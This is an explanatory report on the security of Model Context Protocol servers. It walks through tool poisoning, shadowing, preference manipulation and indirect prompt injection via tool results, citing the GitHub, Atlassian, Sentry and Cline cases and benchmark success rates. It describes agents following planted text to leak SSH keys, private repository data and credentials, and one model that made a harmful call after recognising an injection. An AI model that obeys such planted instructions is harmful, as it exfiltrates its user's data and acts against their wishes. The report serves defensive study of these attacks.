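# Security of MCP servers: how tool-connected AI agents are attacked and defended, and what cybersecurity law requires

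## How an AI agent uses a tool through an MCP server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their support within five months. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the protocol. Developers have written servers for local files, databases, email, calendars and payment systems, and any AI application that supports the protocol can use them.

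MCP exists to reduce the number of connectors developers have to write. Without a shared protocol, ten AI applications and a hundred tools could need 1,000 separate connectors, according to *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), an online guide. With one, each application and each tool needs a single implementation, or 110 in all. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP's risks, that a shared protocol also helps attackers, because an exploit that succeeds once can work against many implementations.

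MCP servers raise security questions that a plain chatbot does not, because they let a model act. An agent is an AI system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of tool calls towards a goal. With an email tool, for example, an agent can send a message as well as draft it. Gaire and colleagues write that MCP gives the model "shell-level privileges", meaning the power to run commands on a computer. This is true of some servers but not of one that only reads a calendar, so the harm an attacker can do depends on which tools the user has connected.

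### Host, client and server

The host is the AI application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor VS Code. Inside the host, each client handles the connection to one server, so a host connected to five servers runs five clients. The server is the program that offers the tools, and it can run on the user's machine or someone else's.

The host is responsible for most of the security work. Under the Model Context Protocol specification's *Architecture* page (2026), the host keeps the conversation, handles the user's consent and controls which servers may connect. Servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

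This isolation prevents a calendar server from reading what the email server returned. But the host combines the output of every server into the one text that the model reads, so words from the calendar server can affect what the model does with the email server.

A server can offer tools, resources and prompts, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) distinguishes them by who controls their use:

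- Tools are functions that the model can call, for instance to write a file or query a database.
- Resources are data, such as the contents of a file, that the host application attaches to the conversation.
- Prompts are ready-made templates that the user picks, often from a menu.

Tools pose the most direct risk because the model can call one without a person choosing that action. Resources can also lead to harm. Gaire and colleagues describe "cross-primitive escalation", in which text in a read-only resource leads the model to call a tool that changes something.

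### A calendar lookup, step by step

Suppose a user has connected a calendar server and asks whether Thursday afternoon is free. The server is invented, but its messages follow the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

The model first needs to know that a calendar tool exists. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server answers in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. One entry in the list might look like this:

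```json
{
  "name": "list_events",
  "description": "List the events in the user's calendar for one day",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "date": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["date"]
  }
}
```

This entry, the tool description, consists of a name, an explanation and an input format. The host gives it to the model together with the conversation. The model does not receive the tool's code, so if the code did something other than list events, the description would not show it.

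From the user's question and the available descriptions, the model produces a request to call `list_events` with Thursday's date. At this stage the request is only text in a set format. The host reads it, may ask the user to approve it, and passes it to the client, which sends the following message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_events",
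    "arguments": { "date": "2026-12-10" }
  }
}
```

For brevity the example omits a block named `_meta`, which carries the protocol version, the client's name and the features that the client supports.

The server looks up the date. If the calendar belongs to an online service, the server typically calls that service with an access token, a digital credential that lets a program use a service within stated permissions. Then it replies:

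```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "14:00-15:00 Budget review; 16:30-17:00 Call with Amira"
    }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds this text to the conversation, and the model tells the user that Thursday afternoon is free apart from those two meetings.

The user has seen the question, the answer and whatever the host displayed in between. The model has received far more, including the description of every tool the host made available and the full text of the result. The server has received the tool's name, the date and some facts about the client, but not the user's question, unless the model copied part of it into the arguments. A manipulated model could also copy private material into the arguments, which is why the Model Context Protocol specification advises clients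 to show the user a tool's inputs before sending them.

That advice and the rule that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call are both marked "SHOULD" in the specification, which means they are recommendations. The protocol doesn't prescribe an interface, and a host that runs calls without asking can still comply. Gaire and colleagues report that human approval is the primary defence against harmful agent actions and often the only one. Approval alone is a weak defence because a single request can produce many calls. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for help preparing for a meeting. The model may check the calendar, search Slack messages and emails, and read documents in Google Drive. A user who has to approve each step may soon stop reading the prompts.

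### Local and remote servers

The same messages can travel in two main ways. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies one of them, the stdio transport, in which the client starts the server as a process on the user's machine and the two exchange messages, one per line, through the process's standard input and output. Connecting a local server therefore means running somebody's program, which has the user's own permissions unless the host or the operating system confines it. An unconfined program can open the user's files and contact the internet without sending an MCP message, and the host's approval prompts will not show any of this.

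A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the client reaches it over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server has one address and can serve many clients, and each client message is a separate HTTP request. The operator's code stays off the user's computer, but the operator receives the data in every call and can change the server at any time without the user installing anything. Remote servers also attract attackers because a single server may hold access tokens for many people. The specification recommends authentication for all connections but does not require it.

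Servers that use HTTP while running on the user's own machine can be vulnerable to DNS rebinding. In this attack, a malicious website tricks the browser into treating the local machine as part of that site, which gives the site access to programs listening there. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to check which site a request comes from, and recommends that local servers accept connections only from the same machine.

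People often use "MCP server" for both arrangements without saying which they mean. Gaire and colleagues cite Traub's warning that this leads to dangerous misconceptions about what a server can reach. Anyone judging whether a server is safe first needs to know whose computer it runs on.

### The redesign of July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, every connection began with a handshake in which the client sent an `initialize` message and the two sides exchanged protocol versions and capabilities. A remote server could then issue a session identifier, which the client had to attach to every later request. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, traces this arrangement to the protocol's original use, connecting a single desktop application to a local process. It worked poorly for large online services that spread requests over many machines, because a session tied the client to the machine that had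 opened it unless the machines shared session records.

The specification dated 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the session. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), each request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities in its `_meta` block, so any machine can answer it. A client can still call `server/discover` to find out what a server supports, but it does not have to. The revision also tightened authorisation and began to retire "sampling", which lets a server request text from the host's model. Sampling will keep working for at least twelve months.

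The protocol has also changed how servers ask for input. Earlier versions let a remote server send its own requests to the client over an open connection. Now a server that needs a confirmation or a missing detail returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, this benefits users because every such question traces back to something they or their agent started.

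The redesign has mixed effects on security. HTTP requests must now name the method and the tool in their headers, so a company's gateway can block or log a particular tool without reading the message body. But some information that was kept in the session now passes through the model. A shopping server, for example, returns a basket number, and the model repeats that number in its next call. The Model Context Protocol specification treats the number as an identifier, not proof of permission, and advises servers with authentication to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use it. On a server without authentication, anyone who learns the number can use the basket. An attacker could try to obtain such numbers with text that manipulates the model.

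The model still reads tool descriptions and results as text. Older software remains in use, and newer clients can fall back on the handshake when they connect to an older server. Research from before the redesign, including the survey by Gaire and colleagues, describes the version with sessions.

### Adoption and governance

Developers usually build clients and servers with software development kits (SDKs), which are packages of ready-made code. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* counted about 656 million downloads of the Python and TypeScript kits in the 30 days to mid-November 2026. In July, the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement put monthly downloads at close to half a billion, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, put them at over 400 million. The number of downloads is not the number of users, since automated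 build systems download the same package repeatedly.

The number of servers has grown faster still. The official MCP Registry, a public catalogue, listed 64,935 of them on 15 November 2026, against close to 2,000 a year earlier. Developers added 16,264 in October alone. A listing does not mean that anyone uses the server, and Anthropic's directory for Claude users held only a little over 950 in July. Use is harder to measure, but it has also risen steeply. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that by August 2026 tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level, though it gives no absolute number.

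In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects. The protocol's maintainers kept control of its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The maintainers are individuals, and the Model Context Protocol governance rules reserve no seats for companies. Lead maintainers have the final say. Since April 2026 there have been two: David Soria Parra, who co-invented the protocol at Anthropic, and Den Delimarsky (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The foundation had 305 member organisations by October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

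The maintainers control the text of the standard but not the tens of thousands of servers built on it. Gaire and colleagues find that many vendors leave securing a deployment to the companies that integrate the software or to end users.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question, the tool descriptions and the calendar entries as one long sequence of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Hosts mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give a user's request more weight than a sentence on a web page. But the marks are just more input to the model, and the training produces only a strong tendency, which unfamiliar wording can override.

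The language models in general use have no separate channels for commands and data, so they lack the cleaner solution that databases have for a comparable problem. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command.

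Strictly separating instructions from data would also get in the way of useful work. If a user asks an agent to go through the to-do list in a file, the agent has to follow instructions it finds in data. The same sentence can be a proper task in one file and an attack in another, depending on who wrote it and what the user wanted. The agent may not be able to tell either from the wording alone.

Prompt injection is the deliberate use of this weakness. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model writes the hostile instructions, usually to get around the developer's limits. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or file, to make it act against its user's wishes. In the calendar lookup, an attacker could put instructions in the title of an invitation, since many calendars accept invitations from strangers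 and the tool's result includes the title. The attacker needs no access to the host, the server or the user's account.

Whether that text does damage depends on the agent's authority. Security engineers use the term confused deputy for a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In the textbook case, a compiler had permission to write to a protected directory where the system also kept its billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. An agent can end up in the same position, because it can read the user's email and the stranger who sent the invitation cannot. An MCP server that acts for many users can also become a confused deputy if it does not check on whose behalf a request is made.

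### Where attackers can enter

Gaire and colleagues list malicious developers, supply-chain attackers and insiders among the threats to MCP systems. The table below groups such attackers by the part of the connection they exploit. An attacker may need to control anything from a publisher's account to a single calendar invitation.

| Point of attack | Attacker | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
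| Tool descriptions | The developer or operator of a malicious server, or someone who has broken into an honest one | The text that one connected server sends in its tool list |
| Returned data | An outsider with no access to the host or the server | One piece of content that a tool will fetch, such as an email, an invitation or a web page |
| Permissions | Someone who can steer the agent, an insider with access to it, or a thief of access tokens | A request that the agent or server will carry out with more authority than the task needs, or a stolen token |
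| Server software | Someone who knows of a flaw in the code of a server or client | Input that reaches the flawed code, such as a tool argument, a web request or a reply from a server |
| Distribution | A dishonest publisher, or someone who has taken over an honest publisher's account | A package, a registry entry or an update that users will install or connect to |

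## Hidden instructions in tool descriptions

Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection through a tool description. Whoever controls a server adds instructions to the text that explains a tool, and the model may follow them. Few users read these descriptions, which developers write for the model, so the instructions can go unnoticed. The attack requires no software flaw, because every message in it is valid under the protocol.

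### How tool poisoning works

Suppose the user from the calendar example has also connected a server that converts currencies. An attack through that server would go as follows:

1. The client asks for the tool list, and the server sends a description of its conversion tool. Someone has added a paragraph telling the model to look up a private file first.
2. The host puts the whole description into the model's context, the text the model reads.
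3. The user sees a short label such as "Convert currency".
4. The user asks for something ordinary. If the model takes the added paragraph for a genuine requirement, it fetches the file and copies the contents into the arguments of a later call.

The protocol does little to prevent the first step. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that a description is free text with no limit on length or content. The notes that explain a tool's individual inputs can also contain instructions.

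Once the host loads the conversion tool's description into the context, it can change how the model handles a question about email or the calendar, even if the tool never runs. Approval prompts don't cover this, because they apply to tool calls, and the model has read the description before it makes any.

### The disclosure of April 2025

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning". The company, which develops security software for agents, reported two experiments with Cursor, an AI code editor.

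In one attack, a malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read a configuration file and a private SSH key and pass both along in an extra argument, and the agent followed them. Such a configuration file often contains credentials for the user's other MCP servers, and the SSH key is used to log in to other computers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed a simplified summary and did not show the key even when expanded.

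In the other experiment, the researchers also connected a trusted email server. The adding tool's description contained a rule about the email tool, and the agent sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The changed recipient was visible only in the arguments of the email call. The agent did not need to call the adding tool for the attack to work.

Invariant Labs wrote that products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier were also susceptible, though the experiments it described used only Cursor. It recommended that hosts show users the full tool descriptions, tie approval to a fixed version because a server can change its descriptions later, and control the flow of data between servers.

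### Shadowing, preference manipulation and look-alike names

Invariant Labs calls the email attack "shadowing", meaning that one server's description changes how an agent uses another server's tool. The attack is hard to notice because the log shows only trusted tools doing roughly what the user asked. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a more secure version of the protocol, instead uses the term for overlapping definitions that cause an agent to call the attacker's tool in place of the trusted one.

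Look-alike names can also cause this kind of substitution. If two connected servers each offer a tool called `send_email`, the agent may pick the wrong one. Hou and colleagues list this separately from typosquatting, in which an attacker gives a whole server a name that resembles a well-known one.

In preference manipulation, an attacker writes a tool's description like an advertisement so that the model chooses that tool over its rivals. The motive can be money, because some servers charge per use or earn advertising income. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight servers and five models in *MPMA*. In most settings, crude praise in a tool's name or description got the tool selected every time. The researchers also used a language model to write subtler versions, which reviewers found less suspicious. *ToolTweak* (2025) raised a tool's share of selections from around 20% to as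 much as 81% by repeatedly editing its name and description.

A user may lose only a little money or quality to preference manipulation. But the chosen tool also receives whatever data the model puts into the call, so the manipulation can help an attacker steal data. It is hard to forbid because honest developers also want models to choose their tools. Many honest descriptions are also poor. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites a study by Hasan and colleagues of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers, which found at least one quality problem in 97.1% of the descriptions.

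### How often the attacks succeed

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning, with 1,348 test cases built around 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers. Each case placed the description of a poisoned tool, which never ran, beside a server's genuine tools and gave the model an ordinary request. The benchmark recorded the model's tool calls and counted an attack as successful only if the model called a genuine tool to carry out the hidden instruction.

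The tests covered 20 model settings, with some models counted twice, once with step-by-step reasoning on and once with it off. On average, 36.5% of the test attacks made the agent do what the attacker wanted. This attack success rate ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed a detail of the user's request, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually just ignored the hidden text.

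MCPTox covers models from 2025 and earlier, and it examines only the tool call a model requests, without running it. Shaikh and Montaruli tested newer models in July 2026 and let the tools run. They connected each agent to a legitimate server with five working tools and to a malicious one, planted a secret in a shared folder, and set up a web server to receive anything the agent sent out. They combined 18 models and 45 attack scenarios with 11 agent frameworks (code libraries for building agents), plus a baseline without one.

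Of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, 2,113 (22.9%) were successful attacks. In 255 of these, the secret reached the web server. In another 487, the agent contacted the server without delivering the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent made a harmful call but nothing reached the server, mostly because the call went to a dummy tool that only recorded it. The 22.9% therefore measures harmful calls, and a real attack might have stolen the secret in more than 255 runs.

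The choice of model made a far larger difference than the choice of framework. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest rate, 0.4%, and Amazon Nova Pro the highest, 49.7%. GPT-5.5's rate was 12.4%. With all models pooled, nine of the 12 setups fell between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI had a lower rate than most, 16.6%, because it will not load two tools with the same name. This stopped the 14 scenarios in which the malicious server had copied a genuine tool's name. None of the frameworks checked descriptions for hidden instructions, and a simple scanner that the researchers built rejected only 20 of the 45 scenarios.

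Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of them it made the harmful call even after identifying the text as a prompt injection.

The lowest attack success rates may understate the risk, because all the scenarios derive from published techniques and some models may have been trained on similar examples. An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, could also succeed more often. Shaikh and Montaruli cite work by Li and colleagues, whose automated method for generating poisoned tools reached a success rate of 84.2% while evading detection.

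### Seven applications compared

A finished application adds its own instructions for the model and its own approval screens, which a test of frameworks leaves out. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, compared seven applications: Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI and Langflow. The study, released in March, calls them clients, though in MCP's own terms they are hosts. All except Gemini CLI ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The journal version, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), reports how they handled four attacks in November 2025:

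- Reading sensitive files: Cursor allowed this once the user approved the call, without warning of the risk. In Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue the model refused. The other three could allow it if the user had given the server access to files.
- Secretly logging the user's tool calls: Cursor did this automatically. Claude Desktop and Langflow would run the logging tool only if the user asked for it, and the other four blocked the attack.
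- Creating a deceptive link: Cursor produced one. Continue gave partial protection by previewing the real address, while the text-only interfaces of Claude Code and Gemini CLI left less room for disguise.
- Downloading and running a script: Cursor and Cline both did so. Langflow tried to download the script but could not run it, and the model refused in the other four.

The researchers also checked the seven applications for protective features. Five accepted tool descriptions without any automatic check, and the other two checked them only partially. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones and could easily miss a stolen key at the far end of a line. The researchers assessed sandboxing, which confines a program to limited parts of a computer, from documentation without testing it.

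Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their design can't establish this, because they hardly varied the model and much of the protection they observed came from the model's refusals. They do show that the same model can refuse in one application and comply in another. In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, the rate for Llama 4 Maverick also varied between setups, by 36.5 percentage points across nine of them, which the pooled figures don't show.

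The study's ranking of products deserves less weight because it lists Cline as one of the two most secure applications, even though Cline ran the downloaded script. The results also describe software that is now a year old.

### Whether more capable models resist better

In the 2025 tests, the more capable models were often easier to manipulate. GPT-4o-mini had an attack success rate of 61.8% in MCPTox, against 14.9% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Switching on reasoning raised the rate for Qwen3-32b from 23.7% to 58.5%. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute this to the models' skill at following instructions. The hidden instruction is to use a normal tool in a normal way, so it seldom triggers the refusals that developers train into models for openly harmful requests. Attacks on weak models may also fail because the models can't complete the steps the attacker wants. Larger models weren't always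 more vulnerable, though, as Qwen3-14b had a lower rate than both the smaller 8b and the larger 32b versions.

Newer results no longer show one direction. These are attack success rates from the July 2026 tests by Shaikh and Montaruli:

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% | Claude Sonnet 5: 1.9% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 21.6% | Mistral Large 3: 43.7% |
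| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 3.6% | DeepSeek-V3.2: 44.0% |

Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each company has invested in training its models to behave safely. Their figure for DeepSeek-R1 needs some caution, because the same model had a rate of 70.9% in MCPTox. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not measure how well each model did ordinary tasks when not under attack, so a model that handles tools badly could look resistant.

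Other tests from 2026 also gave mixed results. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection in general, measured 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a legitimate part of the task and carried them out alongside the user's request.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) examined a related system in which web pages offer tools to agents. It compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of five attacks that relied on the wording of a description, three succeeded less often on average against the newer models, and two succeeded equally often. Two attacks that only required a malicious tool to be available still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time. Training can make a model more suspicious of strange wording, but this helps little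 when the description looks normal.

### Whether a user with a malicious server has already lost

Several software makers do not consider tool poisoning a flaw in their products. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. Microsoft replied that the attacker must already control the MCP server, and that its AutoGen framework's documentation describes such servers as trusted. The company deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet an MCP server as they would any other outside service. LangChain's maintainers answered that their library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged.

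The argument is largely right about an unconfined local server, because it can read an SSH key directly without getting a model to fetch it.

It is much weaker for a remote server, which cannot open the user's files itself and should receive only the calls addressed to its own tools. But a poisoned description can lead the model to collect data from the user's files or from another server, using permissions the user granted for other purposes. In Invariant Labs' email experiment, the malicious server needed only to supply text. Sandboxing a local server does not prevent this attack either, because the agent makes the harmful calls through other tools.

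The objection also assumes that the user should have spotted a bad server, but a safe server can become harmful after someone breaks into it or a developer changes a description. Microsoft (2026) describes a fictional finance team whose agent can reach company records, email and an outside service that checks suppliers' bank details. Someone alters the description of the outside service's tool. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gathers thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary to that service. Every action is within the agent's permissions, and the analyst sees a normal answer.

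Evidence of real attacks is more limited than evidence from tests. Microsoft writes that such techniques were observed in 2026 against a growing range of company agents, but names no victims and gives no count. Hasan and colleagues, as summarised by Huang and colleagues, found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. Those signs do not prove bad intent, because legitimate descriptions sometimes contain instructions too, such as advice to use a different tool.

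A user deciding whether to connect a server should therefore consider everything else the same host can reach. A currency converter that is harmless on its own may still give its operator access to the user's email. Microsoft advises companies to review changes to a tool description as strictly as changes to the agent's instructions, and to enable only the tools the agent needs.

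## Hostile text in the data that tools return

An attacker can manipulate an agent without controlling any of the servers it uses, as in the example of the stranger's calendar invitation. Many legitimate servers return text that strangers wrote, such as bug reports, web pages, support tickets and, most plainly, emails. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that anyone who can email a user can also write to that user's agent.

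Tool poisoning requires a malicious or compromised server, so users can lower the risk by choosing servers carefully. Careful choice helps much less against hostile text in the data that tools return. Even if a company checked every line of an email server's code and approved every tool description, the server would still deliver whatever strangers send, including hostile text.

### From a planted ticket to a second tool call

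The model reads each tool result before it chooses its next step, so any result can change the plan. Users want this when a search turns up something unexpected, but it also lets whoever wrote the result influence what the agent does next.

Willison describes how Cato CTRL, a threat research team, demonstrated the attack on Atlassian's MCP server, which lets agents summarise work and create issues or pages. An outsider submits a support ticket that contains instructions. When an employee uses an MCP-connected AI feature on the ticket, the agent retrieves it, treats the instructions as part of its task, and follows them with the employee's internal permissions. It copies internal data into the outsider's ticket or changes something in the company's system.

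The employee wanted the agent to read the ticket, and the server returned it correctly. The harm comes when the agent then uses tools the company trusts on the attacker's behalf, which makes it a confused deputy. The attacker, who filed the ticket, can collect the data by reading what the agent adds to it.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, uses the term "parasitic toolchain" for attacks that combine individually harmless tools to steal data. According to the paper, the software companies use to detect data leaks can miss such attacks if it does not inspect the contents of MCP messages.

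### Three conditions for data theft

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent when three conditions hold at the same time:

- The agent has access to private data.
- Untrusted content reaches the model, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written or altered.
- The agent has a way to send data out to the attacker.

He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". The last condition is the easiest to overlook, because an agent can send data out without an email tool. If a tool can request a web page or load an image, the address it requests can contain stolen text. A link that the user clicks can also contain stolen text.

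Servers that are harmless separately can meet all three conditions together. The following table shows some typical cases:

| Server | Private data | Text from strangers | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own notes, read-only | Yes | No | No |
| Customer reviews of a product, read-only | No | Yes | No |
| Web page reader | No | Yes | Yes |
| Email, reading and sending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
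| GitHub, with access to public and private projects | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A user can connect the notes and the reviews without exposing data to theft, because the agent has no way to send anything out. Adding the web page reader gives it one. The notes can also contain hostile text once the user pastes an article from the web into them.

None of the three developers would have made a mistake, and none could see the combination. Willison lists 14 AI products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The companies fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. He argues that vendors can do nothing for users who combine tools themselves, and that MCP encourages this. This overstates the problem a little, because the host knows which servers a user has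 connected and could warn about a risky set or block it.

Meeting the three conditions makes theft possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the model still has to follow the planted instructions.

### The GitHub case of May 2025

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Its official MCP server lets an agent work with both kinds through the user's account, so it meets all three conditions by itself. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) demonstrated the result.

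The researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository containing a simple Pacman game and several private ones holding personal projects and information. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, which ran Claude 4 Opus. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, and the researchers filed one while posing as an admirer of the project. According to heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, they asked for the project's introductory file to include more information about the author and a list of all the author's repositories, and added that the author did not care about privacy.

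The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository. The agent read the planted issue, fetched material from the private repositories, and put it into a pull request (a proposed change to a project). Anyone can read a pull request in a public repository, whether or not the owner accepts it. This one revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

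By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the agent. Invariant Labs writes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that even users who see every prompt are protected only if they check all the details of each action.

The server's code had no flaw, and DevClass and heise agreed that the demonstration used no bug. The server returned an issue that the agent was allowed to read, then opened repositories and created a pull request within the permissions of the user's account. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. heise also criticised MCP's weak authentication rules, but stronger ones would not have prevented this attack, because the agent had permission for everything it did.

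Invariant Labs' own report of the case describes a planted issue and a set of demonstration repositories, and mentions no victims. Some later accounts present the case as a crime. Shen and colleagues, for example, describe attackers who planted malicious files in public repositories in early 2025.

Neither GitHub nor Anthropic appears to have published a direct reply, but GitHub later added protections to its server that address parts of the attack. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access tokens. The server blocks a call that contains one unless the user allows it. GitHub acknowledged that this would not stop leaks of other data, which would include a salary or a plan to move abroad.

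In December, GitHub (2025) added two more measures. The server now removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests before passing them to the model. This filter is on by default, but it would leave in place the request in the demonstration, which was written in ordinary visible sentences. Lockdown mode, which users have to switch on, comes much closer to stopping the attack. In public repositories, it withholds issues, pull requests and comments written by people who don't have permission to change the project's code.

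Outsiders file many of the useful bug reports on a public project, and an agent in lockdown mode would not see them. A maintainer who wants an agent to sort those reports therefore can't use the mode. DevClass had pointed out this problem in the spring, when someone proposed a similar filter.

Invariant Labs proposed restricting an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the demonstrated attack, which required the agent to read from private repositories and write to a public one. It would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories, and it would not stop data from leaving through another server, such as one for email. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules. DevClass judged that such tools were not a complete fix either.

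### The Cline release of February 2026

The best-documented case from 2026 affected real users of Cline, an open-source coding tool and one of the seven applications that Huang and colleagues compared. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an agent running Claude to automatically handle problems reported on the tool's public GitHub page. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands on the machine that hosted it.

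The title of each issue went straight into the agent's prompt, and the dangerous tool was the command line. Although no MCP server was involved, the weakness was the same as in the GitHub demonstration, because a stranger's text reached a model that could act on it.

The agent could read the project's code and write to issues, but it could not change the code. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the automated process that published Cline's nightly test versions. Someone who got the agent to run a command could tamper with those files and use them to reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

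In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), security researcher Adnan Khan describes his attempts to warn Cline. He reported the weakness privately on 1 January and tried three more times to reach the company before publishing his findings on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages, and left the exposed one active. The next day an anonymous sender told Khan that they held working credentials. He passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

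On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline replaced the altered version after about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes the grith.ai blog's figure of about 4,000 downloads, though the number of machines may be lower.

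Cline reports that the attacker changed nothing else in the program and that nobody accessed user data. It calls OpenClaw a legitimate project that poses no security risk, but the grith.ai post stresses that OpenClaw has full access to the system it runs on. Although OpenClaw was not malware, the attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware just as easily.

How the attacker got the token is less certain. The grith.ai post states as fact that the attacker used an instruction in an issue title. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the temporary files between 31 January and 3 February, but he could not confirm how they got in and calls the issue-handling agent only the most obvious path. The case is therefore firm evidence that an exposed token led to an unauthorised release, and strong but incomplete evidence that prompt injection exposed the token.

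Cline now plans to give any future automation read-only access and no command line. Its post-mortem describes the old arrangement as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### How often agents obey planted text

*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes Tenet Security's test of an attack through a real MCP server, that of Sentry, a service that collects error reports from apps. Apps send these reports using an identifier that Sentry treats as public, so an outsider can submit false ones. Tenet submitted false reports containing instructions formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing an error. When a developer asked an agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetched the reports through the MCP server and ran the attacker's code with the developer's permissions.

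Tenet reported that the attack succeeded 85% of the time across popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and confirmed that it worked against more than 100 real targets. Tenet also found at least 2,388 organisations whose identifiers would accept such reports. Agents ran the code even when they had been instructed to ignore untrusted data.

Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has a reason to publicise a high figure. The 85% also combines results from several products and covers only one kind of attack, so it isn't a general success rate for hostile tool results. However, Khan's smaller test also found a high success rate. In a copy of Cline's repository, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the planted instruction on every attempt, but Khan does not report how many he made.

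The rates for OpenAI's models were much lower in the INFUSE benchmark. The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the difference in tasks probably explains part of the gap. A developer who asks an agent to fix errors wants it to act on what the error reports contain. An instruction disguised as repair advice therefore looks like part of the job, while an instruction to email a stranger during a hotel search would stand out.

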